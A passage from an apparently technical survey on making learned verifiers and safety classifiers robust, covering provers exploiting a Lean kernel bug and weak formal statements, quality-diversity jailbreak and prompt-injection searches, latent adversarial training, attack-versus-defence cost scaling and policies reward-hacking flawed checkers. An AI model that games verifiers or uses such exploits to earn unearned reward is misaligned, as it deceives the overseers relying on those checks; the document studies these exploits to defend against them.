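Proof assistants such as Lean apply a similar idea to mathematics. A person or model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. If the kernel works correctly and the evaluation uses it, no prover can get an invalid proof accepted through a confident tone or an invented theorem.

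The second condition has sometimes failed. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), the audit of Lean benchmarks that Gupta and Joshi cite, describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof appear successful without the kernel's usual check. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model, relied on this bug. Lean's developers fixed it, which closed that route to every prover at once. Patching is more promising for a program with a precisely defined task than for a learned verifier.

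A more persistent problem is that the kernel checks the formal statement, which may differ from the problem its author had in mind. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a statement that looks right can mean something else. One problem in an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, contained a condition that nothing could satisfy. Anything follows from an impossible condition, so the theorem had a trivial proof. Aristotle, an AI system built by Harmonic, solved a formal version of Problem 124 from Paul Erdős's list, but the statement was weaker than the one Erdős intended, which people noticed only after the system had found an easy proof.

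Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof of a fault. These numbers are not error rates, because many problems appear in several versions and some warnings are false alarms. Half of the 398 proven faults were improper uses of axioms in a single benchmark.

Faulty statements can hurt or help the prover. The researchers corrected 20 problems that were impossible to prove as stated. Two models that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions. Statements that are too weak help the prover, and only this kind of fault lets it get credit for a problem it has not solved. Success rates fell when the researchers tested models on a repaired version of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems.

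Someone still has to judge whether a formal statement matches the original problem, and automating that judgement means relying on a learned verifier again. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of mismatch in 92 problems. The model found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Gupta and Joshi report a system that translated answers into Lean before trying to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right, so roughly one in six was wrong despite passing a formal proof check.

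The risk depends partly on who writes the statement. If people write and check it before the prover starts, they only have to do so once, and the prover cannot change it. If the prover translates the problem, it can choose a statement that is easier to prove, and training would give a sneaky prover an incentive to do so. Formal checking still leaves much less room for error, because a person can usually read one statement more easily than a long proof. It doesn't help with answers such as legal advice or a summary of a novel, because nobody can write down exactly what would make them correct.

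## Does training against more varied adversaries help?

Most answers can't be formally checked, so what a verifier learns about errors depends on which wrong answers its adversary finds. This suggests one reason why hardening is often narrow. A single adversary, trained by a single method, settles on one exploit, and the verifier learns to reject little else. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, proposed this explanation for an earlier result in games between simulated robots, where a program hardened against one adversary resisted it but lost to a new adversary trained in the same way. They conjectured that the program had faced too few kinds of opponent.

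If verifiers patch only known exploits because their training attacks are too similar, developers could make them more robust by collecting more varied attacks. But networks may learn narrow corrections whatever examples they see, in which case training on more varied attacks would only patch more exploits.

### Why a reward for success narrows the attack

Suppose a verifier has two weaknesses. It gives a score of 1 to any wrong answer that contains a certain stock phrase, and 0.7 to any that relies on an invented theorem. Before training, the prover uses the phrase in 0.2% of its wrong answers and the theorem in 0.01%, a ratio of 20 to 1. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of weight 0.1 multiplies each probability by e^(r/0.1), where r is the score. Because the scores differ by 0.3, the ratio grows by a factor of e^3, about 20, and ends near 400 to 1. If the prover adds 1,000 of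 these answers to the training pool, only two or three will use the theorem.

Juneja and colleagues prove that an adversary trained with such a penalty never completely abandons any attack. They describe this as preventing mode collapse, in which a trained model produces only a few of the outputs that would earn a reward. The prover in the example has not completely abandoned the theorem either, but the verifier will see hardly any examples of it.

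Without the penalty, even equally good exploits tend not to survive together. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, under two common reinforcement learning methods with a small enough learning rate, a model choosing among several equally good options ends up choosing the same one every time. An option that gets ahead by chance appears in more attempts, earns more reward and moves further ahead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss of variety to the objective itself, since a model can maximise its average reward without keeping any alternatives.

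### A grid of wrong solutions

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced a simple version called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features, then divides each feature into ranges to make a grid. In a search for fast robots, for example, the grid could hold the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight.

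For a verifier, the grid could hold wrong solutions to mathematics problems, with the verifier's score as the measure of performance. One axis gives the type of error and the other its position in the solution. After a few random attempts, the grid might look like this:

| Type of error | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Misreading of the problem | 0.6 | empty | 0.1 |
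| Invented theorem | 0.3 | 0.8 | empty |

The search then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its solution.
2. Mutate the copy, for instance by asking a language model to rewrite part of it.
3. Confirm that the new solution is still wrong, find which cell it belongs in and get the verifier's score.
4. Keep the new solution if its cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there.

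Suppose the search copies the solution that scored 0.8 and moves its invented theorem to the end, and the new version scores only 0.5. A search for the single best attack would discard this version, but MAP-Elites keeps it because its cell was empty. A later mutation swaps the theorem for an arithmetic slip. The result scores 0.75, so it replaces the slip that scored 0.4. Keeping the weaker attack led to a stronger one of a different type. When the search ends, the verifier can train on the best solution from every cell, so no type of error dominates just because the prover found it first.

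A cell can stay empty because no such solution exists or because the search failed to find one. An empty cell is therefore weak evidence that the verifier handles that kind of error well.

### Old attacks and new searches

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used MAP-Elites to find jailbreaks across a grid of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. One language model wrote the mutations, and another judged which of two prompts drew the more harmful response. They chose a cell first and asked for a prompt to fit it, so they didn't have to classify each prompt afterwards. After 2,000 steps against Llama 2-chat 7B, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked.

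They ran this search 15 times, retrained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the resulting grids, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The share of those prompts that worked fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid worked.

The held-out prompts made the model look far safer than it was because, like the training prompts, they came from a search against the original model. The second search targeted the retrained model, so its result better measures the remaining weakness. Retraining still helped a good deal, since the same amount of search had reached 92% before it. But the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from variety, because both tests used a model retrained on the full range of attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds to help, but report only one.

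In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) found a similar gap without retraining any models. He used MAP-Elites to find attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models, then replayed the attacks from each generation on the others.

| Model tested | Attacks found on other models | Attacks from a new search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B, retrained by Samvelyan and colleagues | – | 39% |
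| Gemma 1 | 4.7–7.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 4.5–6.7% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 1.4–2.8% | 12.3% |

Many attacks seem to work only on the model they evolved against, so old attacks can have low replay rates even if Google never patched them. The attacks replayed on Gemma 1 all came from searches against later models, and most of them failed too. Mitra's figures are also uncertain, because he ran only three searches per model and a second judge confirmed just 74% of the harmful verdicts it checked.

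Developers have kept extending this kind of search. *RainbowPlus* (2025) builds on Rainbow Teaming, and *T-MAP* (2026), which targets tool-using agents, reports a broader range of attacks than rival methods. Coverage can still be patchy, as in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026), where the search filled only 36 of 216 cells. These results describe the attacks found, but a broader collection helps a defender only if training on it makes new attacks harder to find.

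### Populations of opponents

Czempin and Gleave tested more directly whether training against more varied adversaries helps. They trained a game-playing program against a population of opponents, alternating between updating the program and updating the opponents. The opponents had the same design and objective and differed only in their random starting weights. Unlike PSRO, the method did not add new opponents over time. After training, they froze the program and trained new adversaries to beat it.

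One of their two games was Laser Tag, in which players on a grid score points by tagging each other with a beam. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to beat a program that had trained only against itself for 25 million. They needed almost twice as many to beat a program trained against 80 opponents. But training all those opponents took about 80 times as much computing, and the adversaries still won eventually. Adding opponents also helped less as the population grew.

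In the other game, Simple Push, one player tries to work out which of two landmarks is the target by watching an opponent who knows. Training against two opponents made the program much more robust than self-play did, but training against 16 was no better than training against two. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, so a small population can cover them. If they are right, the number of adversaries a verifier needs depends on how many distinct ways there are to fool it. Nobody knows how many there are for verifiers of written solutions.

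The experiment supports the hypothesis only modestly. Opponents that start from different random weights can still learn the same strategies, so the 80 opponents may have learned far fewer than 80 distinct ones. Czempin and Gleave ask whether a smaller population, trained to be as varied as possible, could do as well.

### Rewarding attackers for new strategies

An attacker rewarded for variety can exploit that reward too. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined RL-Hammer, a system that trains a model to write prompt injections against AI agents. RL-Hammer's developers had tried rewarding the model for varying the text of its attacks. The model earned this reward by changing the capitalisation and wording or adding irrelevant text, while using the same strategy each time.

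He and colleagues then compared RL-Hammer with PISmith, which encourages varied word choice during training. They used each system's successful attacks to retrain two small agents, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, in two ways. The table gives the highest success rate among three attacks kept out of training, two of which searched for new injections against the retrained agent.

| Agent and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
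|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of good behaviour | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, imitation of good behaviour | 15.0% | 20.0% |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced a less robust agent than training on RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, even though PISmith had broken into 68.75% of the training tasks for Qwen3-4B, against 33.39% for RL-Hammer, and had supplied 7,132 attacks, against 4,282. The test had only 40 tasks, so three of the four differences amount to one or two tasks each. The first difference, of eight tasks, is large enough to show that a higher success rate in the search does not guarantee better training data.

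To reward new strategies, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, leaving out details of the task. They compressed these descriptions into a small dictionary of strategies, then had another model rate how completely the dictionary explained each new attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker's extra reward was

r = success × (1 − explained)

where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack earns 0.1 if the dictionary explains 90% of it and 0.8 if the dictionary explains 20%. An unsuccessful attack earns nothing, so the attacker cannot profit from gibberish. The researchers updated the dictionary regularly but kept old strategies in it, so that the attacker could not earn the reward again by going back to them.

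The coverage test used attacks from another source. RL-Hammer's dictionary scored about 0.20 on these attacks for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-8B, and stopped improving early. PIPETTE's dictionary reached 0.60 and 0.77. After retraining, two new search methods succeeded against three agents on between 0% and 10% of tasks, even though one method used a MAP-Elites grid and both could make hundreds of attempts per task. Running new searches is a much stricter test than replaying old attacks. However, PIPETTE also changed how the agents learned from the attacks, so the low rates do not measure the benefit of variety alone.

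Developers can also vary the goals they give an attacker. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, note that an attacker rewarded by a general safety classifier might learn to elicit only profanity. They trained their attacker on a list of separate goals, with varied examples of each. It also improved at attacks for goals outside its training, which makes it a promising source of varied data. However, they evaluated only the attacker, not a model retrained on its attacks.

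### Perturbing activations instead of text

A different approach avoids searching for concrete attacks altogether. Latent adversarial training changes a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading an input and producing an output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into an early part f and a later part g, and trained it to solve

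min_θ Σ max_δ L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with the size of δ at most ε

This is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, with the change δ applied to the activations instead of the input. Suppose a verifier is checking a wrong proof. Training finds the small change in activations that would most push the verifier to accept the proof, then teaches it to reject the proof despite that change. Many different texts might push the activations in the same direction, so this could protect against attacks that nobody has written yet.

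Casper and colleagues tested an image classifier on 18 kinds of attack left out of training. Latent training, which alters the network's internal activations, improved the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack 68% more than training on altered images did. Training on altered images often made the network less robust to the unfamiliar attacks. Their text experiment is closer to a verifier, because the model had to decide whether a passage described someone being injured. On new attacks written by people, latent training improved the trade-off only 1.1% more than altering the word embeddings did. The results also depended heavily on which layer they altered. In some text-generation experiments, both kinds of training entrenched a flaw the researchers had planted earlier, which made the model produce nonsense in response to certain keywords.

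The original latent adversarial training method looks for any activation change that makes the model fail. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that looks for changes that produce a particular bad behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request. In Llama 2, this version used over 700 times less computation than a method that trained on concrete attack strings, and matched or beat that method on all but one measure. In Llama 3, it reduced the success rate of one automated jailbreak to 3.3%, compared with 14.3% after ordinary refusal training. The researchers could still find jailbreaks by hand.

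Later tests were less favourable. *MixAT* (2025) attacked each model in several ways and counted a request as a failure for the model if any attack worked. It also compared training on concrete attacks, in the form of reworded requests, with training on continuous changes to the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words. The results for one model, Zephyr-7B, were as follows:

| Adversarial training | At least one attack worked |
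|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Latent, two versions | 97.5% and 52.5% |
| Embedding changes only, two versions | 70% and 67.5% |
| Reworded requests only | 77.5% |
| Both kinds, in separate batches | 22.5% |
| Embedding changes applied to reworded requests | 15% |

These figures are among the clearest evidence that variety helps, because combining two kinds of training attack protected the model far better than either alone. The model trained on both also refused more harmless requests, complying with 74.0% in a standard test, down from 98.8% before training. Refusals cannot explain the whole improvement, since the models trained only on embedding changes refused even more, complying with about 50%, and were still much easier to attack. The attack results move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests only about 40 requests per test, but the gap between the models is much larger than one step.

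Training on activations can also leave a model open to attacks on those same activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that models trained this way resisted attacks derived from other models but were more vulnerable to attacks derived from their own activations. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) adapts the method by training on 66 statements about personality traits that don't mention any harms.

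The size of the activation change is also a problem for verifiers. A correct solution and a wrong one may differ by a single digit, so their activations may be close together. A change large enough to cover many attacks might also erase the verifier's evidence of the error. Training the verifier to reject the solution anyway could teach it to reject correct solutions too.

### When variety misses what matters

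Someone has to choose the features that a quality-diversity search will vary. If a developer lists three types of mathematical error, the search has no cell for a fourth, which may never enter the training data. He et al. reduce this problem by building their dictionary of strategies from the attacks themselves, but it contains only strategies that their attacker has already found. They also use a language model to classify strategies as the same or different, and its distinctions may not match the weaknesses of the model under attack.

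If the verifier accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, the search can fill all nine cells of the grid by adding that phrase to a solution in each. The grid then appears to show nine kinds of successful attack, but all nine use the same exploit. Training on them may make the verifier reject the phrase without improving how it handles arithmetic, misreadings or theorems.

Samvelyan and colleagues encountered a version of this problem and discarded new prompts that resembled the prompts they came from. When they removed this filter, the share of successful prompts rose from 92% to 99%, but overlap in wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the search reused effective prompts across cells. The filter compares only words, so it could not detect when differently worded prompts exploited the same weakness.

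Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) also give a general reason to expect such clustering. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, they argue that the best solutions in a grid often share much of their underlying design, even when their chosen features differ widely. They use this similarity to speed up the search, but for a defender it means that a well-filled grid may cover only a small part of the space of possible attacks.

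Collecting more attacks can also make the training pool less balanced, because the easiest strategy usually supplies the most examples. A grid avoids this by keeping one solution per cell, but it balances the features chosen to define the cells, which may not correspond to the mechanisms behind the attacks. Li and colleagues found that balanced sampling helped Omni-Judge when they sorted the attacks by visible features but not when they used automatic clusters, so variety in the wrong features can be of little use.

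### An experiment on verifiers

To find out whether variety makes verifiers more robust, researchers could harden several copies of the same verifier on wrong solutions from different sources. Every copy should go through the same number of rounds, with the same number of solutions and the same amount of computing spent on finding them. Problems with known answers would provide reliable labels. The sources could be:

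- one sneaky prover;
- eight sneaky provers that differ only in their random seeds;
- eight sneaky provers with a reward for new strategies;
- a grid based on the type and position of the error;
- a grid based on features unlikely to matter, such as the solution's length and tone.

The researchers would then freeze the verifiers and train new attackers against each one. Some attackers should come from another model family, and at least one should use a search method that wasn't used to produce the verifiers' training data. Otherwise, a verifier hardened with a grid might do well only because the test also used a grid. The researchers should record how many training steps each attacker needs, how many problems its exploits work on, and how many correct solutions the verifier still accepts. They would need to repeat the procedure several times, since the result of a single run could be due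 to chance.

If verifiers fail because their training attacks lack variety, those trained on deliberately varied attacks should resist every new attacker longest, including the unfamiliar ones. If they resist only attacks found by searches like those that produced their training data, the results would favour the middle view, that robustness extends as far as the training search. If all the verifiers fail about equally quickly, the problem probably lies in how they learn from attacks. If the grid based on length and tone works as well as the one based on errors, any benefit must come from something other than covering more kinds of error.

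## Does attacking become more expensive faster than defending?

That experiment would measure robustness by the effort an attack takes, counted in the training steps each new attacker needs. Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor, and *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. In the paper's example, one model complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another only on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts scores both as broken, although the second took ten times the effort.

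The relevant measure is how much effort it takes to find the next exploit. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter stops one known bypass of a deployed model in over 99% of cases. Like any result from replaying an old attack, that figure doesn't measure how hard it would be to find another bypass.

### When a higher price is enough

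An exploitable verifier can still be useful if training ends before the prover finds an exploit. Suppose a prover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one at each training step. Over a run of 2,000 steps, it then has an 18% chance of finding one. If hardening reduces the chance per step to 1 in 100,000, the chance per run falls to 2%. Over 20 runs, however, even the hardened verifier has a 33% chance of failing at least once.

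An attacker who can reuse an exploit spreads the cost of finding it over many answers. An exploit that costs $10,000 to find and works on a million answers costs one cent per answer, and doubling the search cost only raises that to two cents. The defender then depends on noticing the exploit and retraining the verifier before the attacker has used it much.

Attackers can also develop attacks on a small model, where searching takes less compute, and then use them on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with models of half a billion and 8 billion parameters. The attacks worked on the larger model for 15% of harmful requests, and more searching on the small model soon stopped helping.

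Let P be the price of the next exploit and C the defender's total spending so far. If P grows in proportion to C^s, doubling the spending multiplies the price by 2^s. Attacking becomes more expensive faster than defending only if s is above 1.

Adversarial training makes this hard because the defender also has to find exploits to train on. In Go, finding the attacks took about 18 times as much compute as training against them. Suppose each round needs 100 new exploits and the search accounts for nearly all the compute. If the compute needed per exploit doubles every round (1, 2, 4, 8), the defender's total is 100, 300, 700 and then 1,500, so it soon roughly doubles every round too, and s is close to 1. If the compute per exploit rises by a fixed amount each round (1, 2, 3, 4), the total grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, and s is close to 0.5. The defender can do better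 by finding exploits with less compute than outsiders need, for example by using the verifier's weights.

### What the units hide

Researchers measure the price in several units, each of which leaves something out.

| Unit | Typical use | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Sneaky provers | The cost of each step, and exploits that work on only some problems |
| GPU-days | Go adversaries | Differences between chips, wasteful training schedules and luck |
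| Queries | Attacks on language models | The computing done between queries |
| Human minutes | Attacks by people | The attacker's skill and tools, and how serious the failure is |
| Arithmetic operations | Comparisons between attacks or models | Human ingenuity, memory limits and waiting time |

Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to count arithmetic operations because this puts different attacks on one scale. Running a model takes about 2NL operations, where N is its number of parameters and L the number of tokens, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 4.2 trillion operations for 300 tokens. They add up the operations for the target, any model that helps the attacker and the model that judges success. Two attacks both broke an unprotected model on every request within ten queries, but one needed 6.4 times as much computing as the other to succeed on half the requests.

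The ranking of defences can also depend on whether the effort to break them is measured in queries or in time. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of a filter for harmful content. Two versions had almost the same rate of serious failures per thousand queries, but testers took less time on average to find a failure in the later one.

### Three rounds against human attackers

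*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment that measured how much human time an attack took. The researchers worked mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury. Accepting such a continuation counted as a failure.

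The original classifier trained on 166,210 labelled examples drawn from fan fiction. The team then carried out three rounds of adversarial training, each with a different source of attacks:

1. Contractors wrote passages by hand, which supplied 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased successful passages. The team kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, which supplied 12,514 examples.
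3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. This supplied 4,904 examples.

People labelled the new examples in each round, and the team trained a new classifier on data from all rounds so far. To keep the total constant, they removed an ordinary example for every one they added. They timed contractors attacking the original and final classifiers. The table gives the average minutes per failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

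| Attack | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, both with and without the tool. But the tool cancelled most of that gain. A contractor with the tool could break the final classifier in 26 minutes, only slightly longer than it took to break the original classifier without the tool. Attacks on the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining weaknesses had probably been there from the start, as in Go.

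Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary continuations. Each classifier accepted two or three of the 2,447 injurious continuations, too few to reveal a moderate improvement. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this low failure rate to very strict thresholds, which made every classifier reject about a quarter of harmless continuations.

The team later said that its first public account of the project was too positive. One member, using the tool, needed only about 40 minutes to write a passage with an explicit, violent death that the final classifier accepted. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline because the instructions rewarded lowering the classifier's score rather than describing serious injuries. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could repeat simple tactics.

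The researchers suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising signs that gave away the contractors' examples. They also found that it had barely learned from those examples. With a standard 50% threshold, it would have accepted over 99% of a held-back set of tool-assisted passages, most of which contained injuries. They therefore did not take the project as proof that adversarial training fails, and suggested using many small batches of attacks, with retraining after each. Although the doubling is good evidence about these contractors and this tool, it is weak evidence about determined attackers looking for serious failures.

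### Larger models, larger budgets

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much compute attack and defence each required. They turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, then attacked them by adding a few tokens to a text. The models they adversarially trained ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round of this training, they added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data.

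On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of training, and more rounds brought it below 5%. But at every model size, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate by increasing its compute more slowly than the defender did. In the notation above, s was below 1, so an attacker who doubled its compute each time the defender did would succeed more often.

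Larger models favoured the defender. They needed fewer rounds of training than small models, though more computing in total, and attacking them took more computing relative to training them. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough hardened model could take more computing than defending it. However, they count the attacker's computing for a single text, and an exploit that works on many texts would need less computing per text.

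The protection also depended on where the attacker added tokens. The attacks used in training added them at the end of the text. Larger models kept most of their protection when the tokens came slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning. When attacks differed from those in training, the resources an attacker needed grew even more slowly as the defender used more.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the data for eight model sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters. On the spam task, the compute needed to reduce a fixed attack's success rate to 10% grew with model size N as N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). Defending a model ten times as large therefore took about four times as much compute. Attacking it took about ten times as much, because the attack ran for a fixed number of iterations and the compute per iteration is roughly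 proportional to model size. This agrees with the finding that size favours the defender. The compute needed for defence also fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% of pretraining compute as models grew.

The exponent is less certain than that interval suggests. Smaller models went through more rounds, which may have inflated their figures and made the growth with size look slower. Among the four smallest models, which all went through the same number of rounds, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. Canale also found that training against a much weaker attack never reached the 10% target at any size, so a favourable trend for one training method does not mean that a less demanding method will work at all.

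Attackers can also choose the method that needs the least computing. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared an attack that needs a lot of computing with one that needs little, on three models from the same family. The table shows the average computing per request, in trillions of operations, that each attack needed to succeed on half the requests.

| Model size | Expensive attack | Cheap attack |
|---|---|---|
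| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 |

The effort required for the higher-effort attack rose twentyfold with model size, but an attacker free to choose between attacks would have needed only 2.8 times as much effort. In a separate comparison, extra safety training raised the effort required for the lower-effort attack from 21.2 to 24.5 but made the higher-effort attack more effective. A defender who measures only one attack can easily misjudge whether the model has become harder to break.

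Attackers may also gain by combining techniques. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) models a defender who divides a fixed budget among all possible combinations. Ten techniques make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of techniques cuts the average budget per pair to about a quarter. This would matter less for a verifier that had learned to check the reasoning.

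Defenders can also use more computation for each judgement. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation while answering improved robustness more in models that had already been adversarially trained. A hardened verifier might likewise benefit from checking each answer for longer, but the developer would have to run the longer check on every answer, including the honest ones.

### Diminishing returns in image classification

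Research on images suggests that the defender's spending can run into sharply diminishing returns. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data. For data of a given quality, one of their formulas for the loss under attack was

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

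where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other symbols are fitted constants. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms, but E remains however much the developer spends. The fits predicted that accuracy under the standard attack would rise slowly and level off near 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues used these predictions to choose a more efficient combination of network size and data. Their best network reached 73.71% accuracy under attack, about three points above the previous record, and took more than 10^21 operations to train. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, hundreds of millions of times as many. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists their network first on the RobustBench leaderboard. The 98 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the same category all date from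 2018 to 2024, so the record may still stand partly because few newer networks have been submitted.

The predicted ceiling is due in large part to a flaw in the test, which wrongly assumes that the limit on changes is always small enough to preserve the correct label. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object, some of which clearly showed a different one. Without those 727 images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%.

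A verifier won't necessarily have the same ceiling if someone checks that every answer used in the test is wrong. The slow improvement below the ceiling is more worrying. But the study held the attack fixed, so it measured only how much the defender gained from using more resources, not how quickly the resources needed to attack increased.

### How far the trends can be extended

Among defences for deployed models, Anthropic's safety classifiers provide the best evidence that successful attacks can come to require a lot of effort. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attack. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against its 2026 successor produced one serious vulnerability and no universal bypass. Attackers did find universal bypasses of a 2025 version and of an intermediate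 one, though bypassing the intermediate version took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic also changed the classifiers' design between versions, so retraining may explain only part of the improvement.

The trends in model size favour the defender. So do the rising number of steps in checkability training and the doubling of human time in the injury experiment, but these two results show only that attacks required more resources, not that the resources needed for attack grew faster than those needed for defence. When Howe and colleagues compared the growth of both at a fixed model size, the attacker had the advantage. The Go results also favour the attacker, since in most cases successful attackers used between 5% and 26% of the defender's compute.

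The trend with model size is the most promising evidence for defenders, but it comes from simple classification tasks and from models much smaller than the best current ones. Nobody has measured it for verifiers of long written solutions. In checkability training, a verifier as large as its prover did not become more robust from round to round, so making the verifier larger may help only while the prover is still larger.

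Because new attacks may be found, extrapolating from trends in attack effort is riskier for the defender than for the attacker. Each measurement reflects the easiest attack tried so far, so for a finished verifier the measured effort can only fall as people find better attacks. Ziegler and colleagues' tool reduced the effort needed by about 40% without any change to the classifier. A steady rise over several rounds is useful evidence about known methods of attack, but a single new method could reverse that rise.

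## Must a verifier used in training withstand the worst case?

A verifier that supplies rewards judges answers only from the model being trained, called the policy. It may therefore need to be robust only to the answers the policy actually produces (on-policy robustness), which should be easier to achieve than worst-case robustness.

### The case for a weaker standard

A verifier's mistake affects training only if the policy writes an answer that triggers it. For example, the judge that Li and colleagues hardened prevented collapse in their training runs, even though a new search still found strings that fooled it.

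An exploit also has to compete with correct answers, which earn the reward too. Egashira and colleagues showed this with an arithmetic checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". When the word always worked, it ruined training. When it worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy did not adopt the exploit and learned almost as well as with an exact checker. The policy started at about 20% accuracy, so using the word earned the reward more often at first than doing the arithmetic. Its accuracy at arithmetic probably passed 50% before it began using the word often. If so, a defender can sometimes stop an exploit from taking over by making it less reliable than solving the problem, without closing it entirely.

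Real verifiers can also make harmless mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which flawed tests accepted some wrong programs during training. The errors inflated the reward but did not hurt accuracy on separate tests, and the amount of reward going to wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps.

However, training is itself a search for the verifier's mistakes, because it samples a very large number of answers and makes the high-scoring ones more common, whether or not they deserved their scores. The policy's answers change during a run, so checking the early ones may miss exploits that it uses later. A longer run also tries more answers, and a stronger policy can write answers that a weaker one could not.

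### How common a rare exploit can become

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far training has moved a policy. For each answer, they take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the answers the new policy writes. The result is in nats, and zero means the policy has not changed.

Suppose the starting policy uses a certain exploit in one answer in a million, so p = 10⁻⁶, and let q be the exploit's probability after training. Sort all possible answers into those with the exploit and those without. Ignoring the differences within each group can only lower the divergence, so

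KL ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

At q = 0.76, answers with the exploit contribute 0.76 × ln(760,000), or 10.29 nats, and the rest contribute about 0.24 × ln(0.24), or −0.34, for a total of 9.95 nats. At q = 0.77, the total is 10.10 nats. A policy that may move 10 nats can therefore use the exploit in about 76% of its answers. It reaches this maximum by multiplying the probability of every answer with the exploit by about 760,000 and scaling down the probabilities of all other answers equally.

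The table gives the maximum for other cases.

| Exploit's starting probability | 1 nat | 5 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 22% | 80% | 100% |
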